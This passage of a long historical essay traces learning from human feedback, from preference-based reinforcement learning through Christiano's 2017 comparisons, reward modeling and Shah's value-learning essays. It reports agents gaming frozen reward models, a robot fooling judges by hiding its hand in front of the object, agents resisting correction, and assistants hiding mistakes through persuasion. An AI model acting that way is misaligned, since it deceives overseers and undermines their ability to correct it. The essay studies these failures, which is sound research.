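In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered a change of goal. Where fruit was plentiful, agents trained by the new method accepted 98% of these changes, while ordinary agents rejected 95%. Agents trained with a large bonus for accepting changes did almost as well there, but worse where fruit was scarcer. These agents often passed up a ripe fruit beside them to look for one that would trigger a change. Hudson has not yet tested the method on language models.

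A MONA overseer has to judge each step, but does not have to notice that a sequence of steps forms a harmful plan. Hudson's method doesn't require the overseer to judge each step, but they do have to notice when something is wrong and know what to change. The new goal favors the same actions as the old one, apart from resistance to correction. In the camera experiment, the agent would therefore still block the camera and push in both boxes, and the new goal would help only after someone noticed and sent a correction. Hudson acknowledges that permanent damage may happen before then, and that people may not know what correction to send for tasks beyond human understanding.

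## Learning from comparisons: where the two lines met by 2018

By 2016, Christiano's design had a human operator score an agent's actions from −1 to 1. In his 2017 experiments, people had the easier task of choosing which of two short video clips showed better behavior. Robotics researchers had begun asking people for such comparisons by 2011, in a field called preference-based reinforcement learning.

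### Ranking instead of scoring

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with swarm robotics in mind, where many robots produce a result together. It is hard to write a reward for one robot when the goal concerns the whole swarm, and an expert can't demonstrate the behavior either. But the expert can watch two attempts and tell which is better. In the method they had introduced a year earlier, the robot demonstrates a behavior and the expert ranks it against the best one so far. The robot then updates its model of the expert's preferences and looks for a better behavior to show next.

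The 2012 version adds a rule for choosing the next demonstration. A candidate's score is the expected value of whichever turns out better, the candidate or the current best. If the current best is worth 5, a candidate certain to be worth 5.5 scores 5.5. A candidate equally likely to be worth 2 or 9 has the same average but scores (5 + 9) / 2 = 7, because the robot can keep its old behavior if the new one is worse. The robot in the off-switch game values waiting in the same way, since the person can reject a bad action.

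Akrour and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the program sets a drug dose each month for a year. After about 15 comparisons, it matched an inverse reinforcement learning program that had started with an expert's demonstration. A simple program simulated the expert, so the result shows how little information the method needs, but not whether people would supply it reliably.

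Comparing whole attempts at a task can be tedious, since a single attempt in Mountain Car lasted up to 1,000 steps. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, therefore used pairs of short runs, often only ten steps long, starting from the same situation. The expert picked the run that looked more like the target behavior. The program asked about pairs on which candidate policies disagreed, much as the robot Simon did, or pairs for which the answer was likely to change its estimate of the target policy the most.

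The expert answering the questions was again a program. In Mountain Car, the learning program gained as much from 50 carefully chosen questions as from more than 500 random ones. The two items in a random pair often looked almost identical, so the answers contained little information. On two of the other three test problems, choosing questions carefully made little difference.

### Two clips and a choice

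These early agents had simple policies and worked on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used neural networks that played video games from the screen or controlled simulated robots. Such agents may need thousands of hours of practice, far too much for people to give feedback on each action. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices, and used its predictions as the agent's reward. People had to review less than 1% of what the agent did.

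The method works as follows:

1. The program takes two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
2. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program records every answer except "can't tell".
3. It adjusts the reward model to fit the recorded choices.
4. The agent practices, using reinforcement learning to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
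5. The program selects new pairs of clips from the agent's latest behavior.

These processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps practicing while people answer.

The reward model gives a number to each step, but people judge whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities of preference. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

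*P* = exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)]

Suppose each clip has 25 steps, and the reward model gives 0.08 to every step in clip 1 and 0.04 to every step in clip 2. The totals are 2 and 1, so

*P* = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

If the person chooses clip 2, training raises the predicted rewards for steps like those in clip 2 and lowers them for steps like those in clip 1.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the choice is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the probability in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71 and limits any such probability to at most 0.95. Without this assumption, one slip on an easy pair would look like very strong evidence that the reward model was wrong.

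Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 give the same probability as 2 and 1. This avoids a problem TAMER had with human reward. In the example of the dog and the flowers, the owner's praise for taking the path shrank as the dog improved. But the path stayed 4 ahead of the lawn, so someone comparing the two routes would always have chosen the path.

Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips more consistently than they could score them. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores even when the scores came from a program and were perfectly accurate, because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In the video games, neither format was consistently better.

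The instructions narrowed what an answer could mean by telling people to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, regardless of how the agent had got there. Sophie's teachers had no such instructions and used a single number for praise, hints and encouragement.

To select new pairs, the program trained three reward models on different samples of the choices. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones the models disagreed on most. This approach is again similar to Simon's, but in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

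### What people taught the agents

Contractors provided most of the human feedback. They took an average of three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips, and between half an hour and five hours to give feedback for a whole task. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with feedback from an oracle, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

| Task | Human choices per task | Result |
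|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 | Mixed, from failure to better than training on the game's score |
| Robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars | about 1,300 | Learned, with some confusion when the background changed |

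In robotics, a human choice was between half as useful as the oracle's and equally useful, depending on the task. On a task with a four-legged robot, people did better than the oracle because they were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The Atari games were harder. In most of them, human choices worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of choices from the oracle. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a similar agent trained on the score. The score-trained agent had trouble discovering by chance how to overtake, while people rewarded any progress toward passing a car. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

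The last three tasks in the table had no ready-made reward, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience for the agent. The researchers spent two hours writing their own reward function for a backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. People could evidently teach a movement that was easy to recognize but hard to describe in code.

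### When the feedback came only at the start

The program normally collected 500 Atari comparisons from an untrained agent and the other 5,000 as the agent learned. In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, 5,000 for each Atari game and 700 for each robotics task, and the oracle answered them. The agent then trained on a reward model that received no further feedback.

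These agents did poorly. In Pong, a simple tennis game in which a player scores by hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long rallies, repeating the same movements.

In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg explain how an agent can learn to exploit errors in its reward model. As the agent explores, it reaches situations that the feedback did not cover, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If the model overestimates the reward, the agent learns to seek out those situations.

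For example, suppose an untrained Pong player loses most points quickly, so the early clips contain no long rallies. The reward model correctly learns to give −1 for a lost point and 1 for a won one, but it wrongly gives 0.1 for each return in a long rally. Ignoring discounting, 20 returns are worth 2, twice as much as winning the point. A few comparisons between a rally and a winning shot could correct this, but the agent doesn't produce such a rally until after the oracle has answered its last question.

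The experiment is direct evidence for giving feedback during training because the alternatives had nearly the same number of labels and used the same learning method. The oracle made no mistakes, so human error cannot explain the failure. The alternatives differed in when the program asked its questions, and therefore in what behavior the questions were about. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be intertwined with the agent's learning. The averages come from only three runs per Atari game and five per robotics task, but the mechanism is easy to understand and later work found it again.

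If the early clips were the only problem, a reward model trained on feedback from a whole run should be safe to reuse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine games with expert demonstrations and comparisons, froze the reward model from a successful run of each game, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

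The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse because they found behavior that the model overrated, so their predicted reward rose while their actual score fell sharply. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. With continuing feedback, performance sometimes dropped for a while, but annotators could mark an exploit as bad once the agent used it often.

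This is stronger evidence for continuing feedback than the Pong rallies, because the frozen models had already learned from competent play and a new agent could still find errors in them that the previous agent had never exposed.

However, neither experiment followed an agent after training. Only the agent's behavior changed, while the games and the oracle's preferences stayed the same. Shah's argument concerned systems that act for a very long time while technology and people's wishes change. In both cases, the agent meets situations that earlier feedback did not cover, so the experiments support the general reasoning, but they cannot show how often a finished system would need correction. The 2017 program asked questions less often as training went on. Under its Atari schedule, the rate after 50 million frames would be only about one-eleventh of the starting rate.

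Mistakes in Atari are also harmless. An annotator can let an agent exploit a loophole many times before correcting it, which would be unacceptable if the agent were driving a car.

Even during training, continuing feedback did not correct errors that people failed to notice. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to fool the people judging the clips by putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to see. More feedback from the same view might have reinforced the behavior.

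Ibarz and colleagues also found that annotators trying to encourage exploration trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behavior by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Human feedback was clearly worse than the oracle's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and clearly better only in Beamrider.

### Two fields in one reference list

Christiano and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's work on TAMER, the paper on COACH, and a 2011 experiment in which Pilarski and colleagues had people train the controller of a prosthesis. They explain that they did not simply adopt these methods because COACH and Pilarski's system learned only while the trainer was giving feedback, which is impractical for an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice, and because TAMER had learned only much simpler tasks. They credit Akrour's group with the same basic approach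 and say that their own way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's.

The same list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of this model in which the person can only state preferences. This makes their paper the strongest documented link between human-trained agents and alignment research before Shah's essays. Christiano, the first author, had proposed the approval-directed agent three years before the paper.

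The list omits Horvitz's interfaces, Crayons, the survey by Amershi and colleagues, and Christiano's own essays on approval. Its closest entries to the first three are a few tools for designing animations and pictures interactively.

Arthur leaves long-term effects to Hugh's judgment, whereas the 2017 agent adds up predicted rewards over time, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step in Atari and 0.995 in robotics. Its trainers judge a second or two of behavior, and the agent works out what leads to more of the behavior they prefer.

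This allows the agent to find strategies that its trainers would not have thought of, including useful sacrifices. But it also gives the agent reason to accept losses in order to reach an error in the reward model. Suppose the model mistakenly gives 1 for every step spent in one corner of a game, 0 for staying elsewhere and −1 for each of the 20 steps needed to get to the corner. With a discount of 0.99, the trip is worth about −18 and remaining in the corner forever is worth about 82, so the agent makes the trip. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would not take the first step.

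The 2017 design is therefore closer to the office robot in the discussion of Shah's essays than to Arthur. Its agent maximizes the current estimate of the reward while people revise that estimate, and in Atari the agent had no way to stop them.

### The reward modeling agenda

In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* developed the method into a research program. Leike, Martic and Legg, who had worked on the earlier paper, wrote it with other colleagues. The program separates learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's task, from learning how to achieve it, which is the agent's. Researchers can then check the reward model on its own and replace the agent with a better one as techniques improve.

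The agenda assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, much as it learns to distinguish cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

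In some cases, checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, such as when an agent answers a difficult question with "yes". The researchers suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. This helps only if the person can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

For outcomes that people cannot judge alone, the agenda proposes recursive reward modeling, the method that Shah cited. Suppose an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading the whole book after every attempt would take too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each assistant has a simpler job than the agent, and people train it by reward modeling too. If nobody evaluates some aspect of the book, the agent may change it in any way that raises its reward. The researchers left open whether the assistants' mistakes would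 grow from one stage to the next.

The agenda considers TAMER and COACH as alternatives and concedes that short-sighted agents may be safer in some respects, because harmful plans often take several steps to yield reward. It objects that the trainer has to micromanage such agents, which limits their ingenuity and makes the trainer responsible for avoiding long-term harm. With reward modeling, the user only has to evaluate outcomes.

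The researchers recommend training the reward model alongside the agent, citing the experiments with early and frozen feedback. Training them together lets people correct loopholes and keeps the feedback relevant to what the agent is currently doing. The researchers would also like the agent to help decide when it needs feedback, based on its uncertainty, because constant supervision would be too expensive.

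But this kind of feedback comes only after the assistant has acted, and there are some emails it should never send even once. The researchers therefore also want people to judge situations that have not happened yet, perhaps by describing them in words. Knox's work with the robot Nexi had a similar aim.

The agenda calls reward gaming, the exploitation of errors in the reward model, possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. It treats tampering, in which the agent interferes with the reward process itself, as a separate problem. One proposed remedy is an agent that evaluates future outcomes by its current reward model. Such an agent has no incentive to rewrite its reward, but it may have an incentive to stop people from doing so, as the office robot shows.

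The researchers answered that a correct reward function would penalize such resistance, along with all other unwanted behavior. They argued that such a function must exist if acceptable behavior is possible, since it could reward the agent whenever everything it had done so far was acceptable. They left it to future experiments to test whether a reward model could learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

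## What the 2018 essays took from earlier work

In January 2019, Shah argued that AI tools could help people give feedback on hard questions, and he cited recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues had proposed shortly before. A citation is the best evidence of influence. Shared authors, or an older text reposted beside Shah's essays, show how an idea could have passed from one work to another. Resemblance alone shows very little, because people often arrive at the same idea separately. By these standards, Shah used COACH directly and took a good deal from Christiano through reposted essays and discussion. He did not name Horvitz's interfaces, Crayons or TAMER in the essays on narrow value learning.

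In an essay on future directions for narrow value learning, Shah called it a huge field that people already worked on under other names, and said he could not do it justice. He found much of this work of limited use because researchers often improved an algorithm by building in knowledge of one domain, or chose by hand the features on which the reward depended. He did not think anyone could do this for much more powerful systems. Knox and Stone, for example, gave TAMER's Tetris player 22 features of the board.

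### What a person's feedback means

In an essay on the human side of interaction, published on 24 January 2019, Shah noted that a system must assume something about how feedback relates to what a person wants before it can learn from that feedback. Shah thought that a bad assumption about this explains the well-known story in which someone rewards a machine for making paperclips. The machine treats the reward as a complete description of what to do in every situation, which no person would do.

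In the two essays, Shah compares the assumptions behind several methods.

| Method | What the person provides | What the system assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A reward function | It works well in the training environment but may be wrong elsewhere |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | The person tends to choose better actions, with random mistakes |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Behavior around the system | The person expects the system to be roughly rational |
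| COACH | Praise and blame | The person is criticizing what the system currently does |

Inverse reward design, a method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, suits the boat race in which a designer rewards points. "Collect points" and "win" explain the designer's choice of reward equally well, since both lead to the same behavior on the training course. Suppose that on a new course the boat can circle forever for 300 points or finish first with 40, and that winning is worth 100. Circling then scores 300 if the goal is to collect points and 0 if it is to win, while finishing scores 40 and 100. Circling has the higher average, 150 to 70, but the method plans for the worst case, which is 0 for circling and 40 for finishing, so the boat finishes. Shah adds that a system that detects such a conflict could also ask the designer.

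The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is Boltzmann rationality. If *Q*(a) is what action a is worth to a person, the probability that they choose it is

*P*(a) = exp(β*Q*(a)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. With two actions and β equal to 1, this is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of video clips.

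The formula treats every human weakness as random error. Suppose someone puts off a tax return for ten evenings, although filing it on any evening would be worth 1 unit more to them than waiting. With β equal to 1, the chance of putting it off is 27% on each evening and about two in a million for all ten. A system using the formula will conclude that the person doesn't want to file the return. Christiano had made the general point in "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", an essay reprinted in the series. In an introductory note, Shah wrote that understanding people's biases seemed very hard even with infinite data.

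Shah cites COACH in only one sentence, in the essay on future directions, for the finding that people asked for a reward signal instead give a critique of current behavior, which an agent should not maximize. The citation supports the claim that a system can misread even sincere feedback. It also adds evidence about real people, because MacGlashan and colleagues had tested their assumption in a user study, whereas Boltzmann rationality is mainly a convenient model.

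Shah's summary slightly overstates that evidence. Not everyone in the virtual dog experiments gave a critique, and many people praised the dog simply for being on the path. Shah also uses only the observation and doesn't discuss COACH's learning rule. He goes on to ask whether researchers can weaken such assumptions or at least make them more realistic.

Some methods might avoid the problem. Shah mentions debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a person with AI assistants trains a more capable system. A system that learns how people reason may also learn how they interpret one another, without anyone having to write a formula for it. But people still have to perform their roles correctly. A debate judge, for example, must reward the system that provided the most true and useful information, or the debaters will learn to provide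 something else.

### Methods from Shah's own colleagues

Many of Shah's references are to work by his Berkeley colleagues. He was working with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's introduction to its interview with him. All three co-wrote the papers on the off-switch game, inverse reward design and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which the series cites.

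The series takes its most detailed model of interaction from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Only the person, whom Shah calls Alice, knows the reward function. In the best solution, Alice typically teaches the system by acting in ways that reveal what she likes. The system can also query her without words, by taking actions she would respond to differently depending on her preferences. For example, to learn whether she wants tea or coffee, a robot can put both on the table and see which she picks up.

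Simon, the robot in the active learning experiments, similarly tested a rule by requesting a new pair of shapes. But Simon's questions came from a method for choosing examples, while Alice's robot asks because the answer will help it earn more reward. Shah took the model from his colleagues' work, so the similarity isn't evidence that he drew on the experiments with Simon.

He also cites *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, another paper from the Berkeley group, for the point that a robot can sometimes serve people better by acting on what it has learned about their preferences than by following each order. If someone prefers the quicker of two routes but gives the wrong order one time in ten, a robot that always obeys takes the slower route 10% of the time. A robot that has inferred the preference from many orders can ignore the mistakes. Shah uses this as evidence of a tension between performance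 and obedience, which also affects whether a system lets people switch it off.

Shah points to active learning for how a system should choose its questions, but calls it "far too large a field" to summarize. He mentions only *Active Inverse Reward Design*, in which the system asks a designer to compare possible reward functions and picks the comparisons that should teach it the most. He says he included it because he had already discussed inverse reward design and was a coauthor. He uses none of active learning's results about human teachers in his argument. Dragan's research on how people and robots interact was a possible route to those results, but the essays show no sign of it.

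Shah could also have found TAMER through a reference, since Shah cites the method of Leike and colleagues, who discuss TAMER as an alternative to reward modeling. This is much weaker evidence of a connection than Shah's own mention of COACH.

### The aside about human-computer interaction

The essay on the human side of interaction also covers how people should produce their feedback, which depends on the method. Inverse reward design only requires a designer to test the reward thoroughly in the training environment, while inverse reinforcement learning requires near-optimal demonstrations. Shah suggested training overseers to give the feedback that their system expects. Overseers might also answer more cautiously than usual for a while, so that the system learns to avoid risks and keep options open.

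Shah remarks in parentheses that this is "very reminiscent of human-computer interaction". He suggests seeing alignment as the problem of giving people better and easier tools for controlling an AI system. On this view, programmers first wrote instructions, then reward functions, and researchers were now trying to improve on those with comparisons, rankings and demonstrations. In the series' conclusion, he compares training overseers to training the operators of computer systems, and says it could benefit from insights from human-computer interaction.

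These remarks refer to a field in general, and Shah names no interface, experiment or researcher from it. They also contribute little to the argument. The parenthesis offers a helpful comparison but no premise, since Shah bases the case for feedback on control theory and the case for training overseers on the fact that each method interprets feedback in its own way.

There are two similarities to earlier work, but neither is evidence of borrowing. Shah wrote that most research adapted AI systems to people, and that there were probably also gains in having people adapt to the systems. In the user studies, the cellist who made her bow strokes more distinct for the Wekinator had adapted in this way years earlier. A reader also asked Shah what a system should do when its user is asleep and it can't ask. This is close to the choice between acting, asking and waiting that Horvitz had analyzed in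 1999.

Michael Littman, who co-wrote the COACH paper, later gave a talk at Shah's research center called "The HCI of HAI", or the human-computer interaction of human-compatible AI. The talk moved from direct programming through reward functions to learning from people, much as Shah's parenthesis had. Since it came after the essays, the similarity doesn't prove where they got the idea. At most, it shows that a researcher who had worked on human reward saw the same connection.

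Shah did borrow from other distant fields. In his essay on human norms, published on 20 January 2019, he cites *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, which compares instructions for an AI system to a contract. No contract lists everything the parties expect, so they rely on shared norms to fill the gaps. For example, a cleaner knows not to break the vases without being told. Shah also mentions ad hoc teamwork, which is research on agents that must join a team they have never practiced with, for instance in soccer. He proposes restating AI safety as the problem of dropping an AI agent into a "team" of humans so that it coordinates well with them. This is probably the closest he comes to mixed-initiative interaction, and he reached it through research on teams of agents.

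### Christiano's essays beside Shah's

The link to Christiano is much better documented. The AI Alignment Forum launched with three featured series, Christiano's *Iterated Amplification*, Shah's *Value Learning*, and *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. In late 2018, Christiano's series reprinted the 2014 essay on approval-directed agents to open its part on basic intuitions. One reader there explained the idea's appeal by saying that it needs an overseer only slightly smarter than the agent, who can notice its mistakes and correct them interactively. People were therefore discussing approval-direction and continuing correction on the same website shortly before Shah wrote about interaction.

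Shah's series also reprinted Christiano's essay on two ways of learning what a person wants. The earlier copy on Arbital, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describes an ambitious system as one that learns preferences about the very long term. It could keep pursuing its user's goals if the user died tomorrow, and could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want if humanity disappeared. Over months and years, it might pursue very different subgoals from its user's because it expected them to work better. A narrow system learns the subgoals the user already has, such as scheduling an appointment.

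The reprint appeared between Shah's definition of narrow value learning on 10 January 2019 and the interaction essay on 15 January. Shah had defined the term by how a system behaves within a domain, but his argument for feedback relies on Christiano's definition because it assumes that people's instrumental values change. For example, a user who wants to get to an appointment on Tuesday no longer has that goal on Wednesday. A system that understood the user's ultimate aims might work out what to do next, but one that had learned only about the appointment would need new information.

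That reasoning became explicit after a reader compared the interaction essay with Christiano's. The reader had thought that ambitious and narrow value learning differed in how much of a person's values the system learns, but now had the impression that they differed in how much feedback it needs. The reader pointed out that these are separate questions, so there are four combinations. Shah replied that his point applied only to narrow systems that act over a long period, and promised to add a sentence saying so. The summary at the end of the essay now includes this.

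Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, also gets its direction from a person, since it follows Hugh's judgment and has no goal of its own. Shah's hope for a human and an AI system that are goal-directed only together has the same structure. Christiano's work likely influenced Shah here, but Shah does not credit him with the idea in the interaction essay.

In the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah discussed how far such a system counts as goal-directed. He wrote that an agent is clearly goal-directed if it maximizes a known utility function, and not if it maximizes no simple function. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning falls somewhere between, because a goal drives the system's actions but comes from someone else. A reader compared a system that studies its overseer to help her with one that studies a racing car to make it go faster. Both need to observe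 and experiment, the reader wrote, but only the second seemed to have dangerous subgoals. Shah thought this was basically right.

The comparison holds only if the system correctly understands what helping means. The same reader had worried that a system might learn some substitute for its overseer's wishes, and Shah agreed that misinterpreting human behavior could give it a different goal, possibly with catastrophic results.

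The 2018 essays did not adopt Christiano's rule of taking the action the overseer would rate highest. Shah's simplest loop maximizes estimated future reward instead. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* lists some alternatives to a single long-term goal. They include following instructions with common sense, corrigible AI and a collection of limited AI services, but not approval-directed agents.

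Shah knew about approval-directed agents. In the comments on *What is narrow value learning?*, he agreed with a reader that they would count as narrow value learning under his definition. He would have included them under Christiano's definition too, because an agent that predicts approval well has to learn people's instrumental goals. But the idea of using disapproval to prevent tampering was new to him when a reader suggested it, which indicates that he had not connected Christiano's proposal with the problem of blocked corrections. In the essay on future directions, he still listed that problem as open and asked for other ideas.

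Christiano's account of corrigibility had more influence. Shah deferred to it in his list of alternatives and expected narrow value learning to contribute to safety mostly by making some form of corrigibility possible. One reader doubted that a system could learn people's narrower goals without a fairly good idea of what they ultimately care about. Shah agreed that it would need some idea, for example that people don't want to die, but not one it could turn into a function and maximize. The reader compared this to a human assistant who understands the boss's deepest values but doesn't try to maximize them directly, and asked whether Shah wanted to use narrow value learning to implement corrigibility. Shah preferred this description of his position to any earlier one, though it still felt slightly wrong to him. He was slightly more optimistic about directly training a system to be corrigible,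 for instance by having it imitate an overseer who behaves that way.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai questioned whether people should have this role at all. In the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Dai asked whether Shah was more hopeful about systems without goals of their own or equally pessimistic about everything. Dai was about equally pessimistic, because goal-directed agents have advantages that may be hard for the alternatives to match.

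One advantage of goal-directed agents is a body of theory that might eventually let researchers reason rigorously about their safety. Dai didn't know whether a comparable theory of corrigibility could exist. Another advantage is economic efficiency. Goal-directed agents have it from the start, while designers of an alternative must achieve safety and efficiency together, and competition might push them back toward goal-directed designs. Goal-directed agents can also more easily avoid what Dai called "human safety problems", which are failings of the humans in the loop such as drifting values and vulnerability to manipulation.

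Shah mostly agreed that these were advantages. He would have preferred a formal theory to an informal solution but did not think there was time to develop the theory. Dai answered that theory also makes informal thinking less confused. Shah also argued that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. A controller that raises a factory's output by 5% but has a 10% chance of destroying the factory is a bad investment. If everyone involved understood the danger, the alternatives would have a lower standard to meet. Shah admitted that people might underestimate the risk or build the system anyway to win a race.

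Human failings were the hardest part. When Shah objected that a goal-directed agent also gets its goal from people, Dai suggested that the goal could instead come from idealized humans, an algorithm for settling philosophical questions, or a list of values that people write down. Shah replied that people could also tell a system without its own goals to use the philosophical algorithm, and Dai accepted that this would help both approaches about equally. Shah pointed out that the written list would help only if people are better at stating their values than at living by them, which is true only in some situations.

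That left idealized humans. Dai worried that something might corrupt real people before they could defer to their idealized selves. Suppose it will take twenty years to build a system that can work out what an idealized version of its owner would want. By then, years of persuasive advice may have convinced the owner never to ask. An agent that follows the real owner's wishes would then not defer to the idealized owner, but an agent whose final goal is to do so still would. Dai saw no other way to recover from such corruption.

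At the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that a goal-directed AI aimed at idealized humans could solve these problems, though he remained unsure about the alternatives. His concession assumes that someone has correctly defined an idealized human, and he had already argued that this kind of specification is very difficult. Dai did not claim that goal-directed approaches were more promising overall.

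Dai's phrase appears again in the interaction essay, where Shah mentions "human safety problems and manipulation". In another discussion, he said he wanted to study a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person's reward changes over time for outside reasons. He called this an incorrect model of what happens, and noted that it fails once the system can predict how the reward will change.

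It is also unclear which influences a system should avoid. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader proposed learning people's values in two stages. The system would first find out how people want to live while they work out their values, for example in a safe place with time to think and talk. It would then learn their values only from lives lived that way. Shah pointed out that this assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go. The reader admitted to being almost certainly wrong about that, and wanted protection from manipulation only because no one knew how to let an AI argue about values safely.

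In the conclusion to the series, Shah explained that the "humans" whose feedback he considered necessary could be anything known to share people's values, including idealized humans and good enough imitations. Dai's agent defers to idealized humans, so it would meet this requirement even if no real person gave it feedback.

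## What the 2018 essays left aside, and whether it mattered

By 2018, people who built interactive systems had learned several things that Shah's essays made little or no use of. They knew that questions burden users and need to be well timed, and that people's goals and feedback shift as they see what the learner does. They also knew that people want to give more than labels, and that nobody can tell whether a design works until real users have tried it. None of this refutes the claim that a system acting on its own for years needs fresh information about what people want, but the omissions matter more to someone who has to build such a system.

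### The case for leaving it aside

In the essay on future directions, Shah explained why he passed over most of the existing research. Many people already worked on narrow value learning, but he argued that the problems that matter for long-term safety were a particular subset, which seemed quite neglected. One was how to combine narrow value learning methods without creating a system that looks, at each moment, like an agent pursuing a fixed goal. As far as he could tell, nobody outside the AI safety community was working on that. Software companies, by contrast, have good reason to fund research on when to interrupt a customer.

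The older systems also differed from the ones Shah had in mind. They were less capable than their users, who could read the email or hear the sound for themselves. They had no incentive to influence feedback, since Crayons was not rewarded for eliciting one brush stroke rather than another. Their mistakes did little harm and usually showed up at once.

Borrowing from this research could even do harm. Interface designers often judge a design by whether users like it and how rarely they have to correct it. Two assistants might each make ten mistakes a week, but the user notices eight of the first's and only two of the second's because the second explains its work more persuasively. The second would look better by both measures. These measures are reasonable for a calendar program, but they reward hiding mistakes when a system can influence the person judging it.

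This is a strong argument against copying the older methods unchanged. How much else it rules out depends partly on how soon AI systems stop resembling the older ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019, Shah partially endorsed arguments that AI would be safe by default. He expected AI to develop gradually, which would let people correct systems while using them. If he was right, people will spend years supervising systems whose mistakes they can mostly see and reverse.

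Some data support this for early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a long-running agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

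The three differences also all concern the machine. The people giving feedback have the same limited patience and attention as the people who taught Simon or sorted the Enron emails. Findings about people should therefore hold up better than findings that depend on the learner being harmless.

### Asking at the right moment

Shah left the choice of questions to research on active learning and, unlike Horvitz, did not account for the burden of questions on the user. A designer who followed this approach would have the system ask whichever question it would learn the most from, and keep asking as long as it learned anything from the answers. If users complained, the designer might tell the system to ask only when its confidence fell below some level, but that rule ignores what is at stake in each decision.

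Dong and colleagues put the price back. Their agent calculates the net value of a question as

net value = E[value of the best action after the answer] − value of the best action now − *c*

where *c* is the burden on the user. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is positive. In their experiments, guessing an animal correctly was worth 1 and diagnosing a disease correctly was worth 10. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of one candidate and 30% sure of another, and a single question would settle it. The answer is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the animal and 10 − 7 = 3 for the disease. If *c* is 0.5, the agent should ask about the disease and simply guess the animal. A rule that says to ask whenever confidence is below 80% would ask about both.

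This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. However, the researchers chose the penalties themselves, so the result supports the rule but doesn't measure how much real people mind being asked.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, came closer to that question by varying what they told the agent about its user. They removed information from well-specified tasks and had a language model, playing the user, supply it on request. On one set of 100 tasks, with three attempts at each, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once when it had full instructions, 47% when information was missing, and 78% when information was missing but it could ask questions. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user across 300 attempts.

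| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
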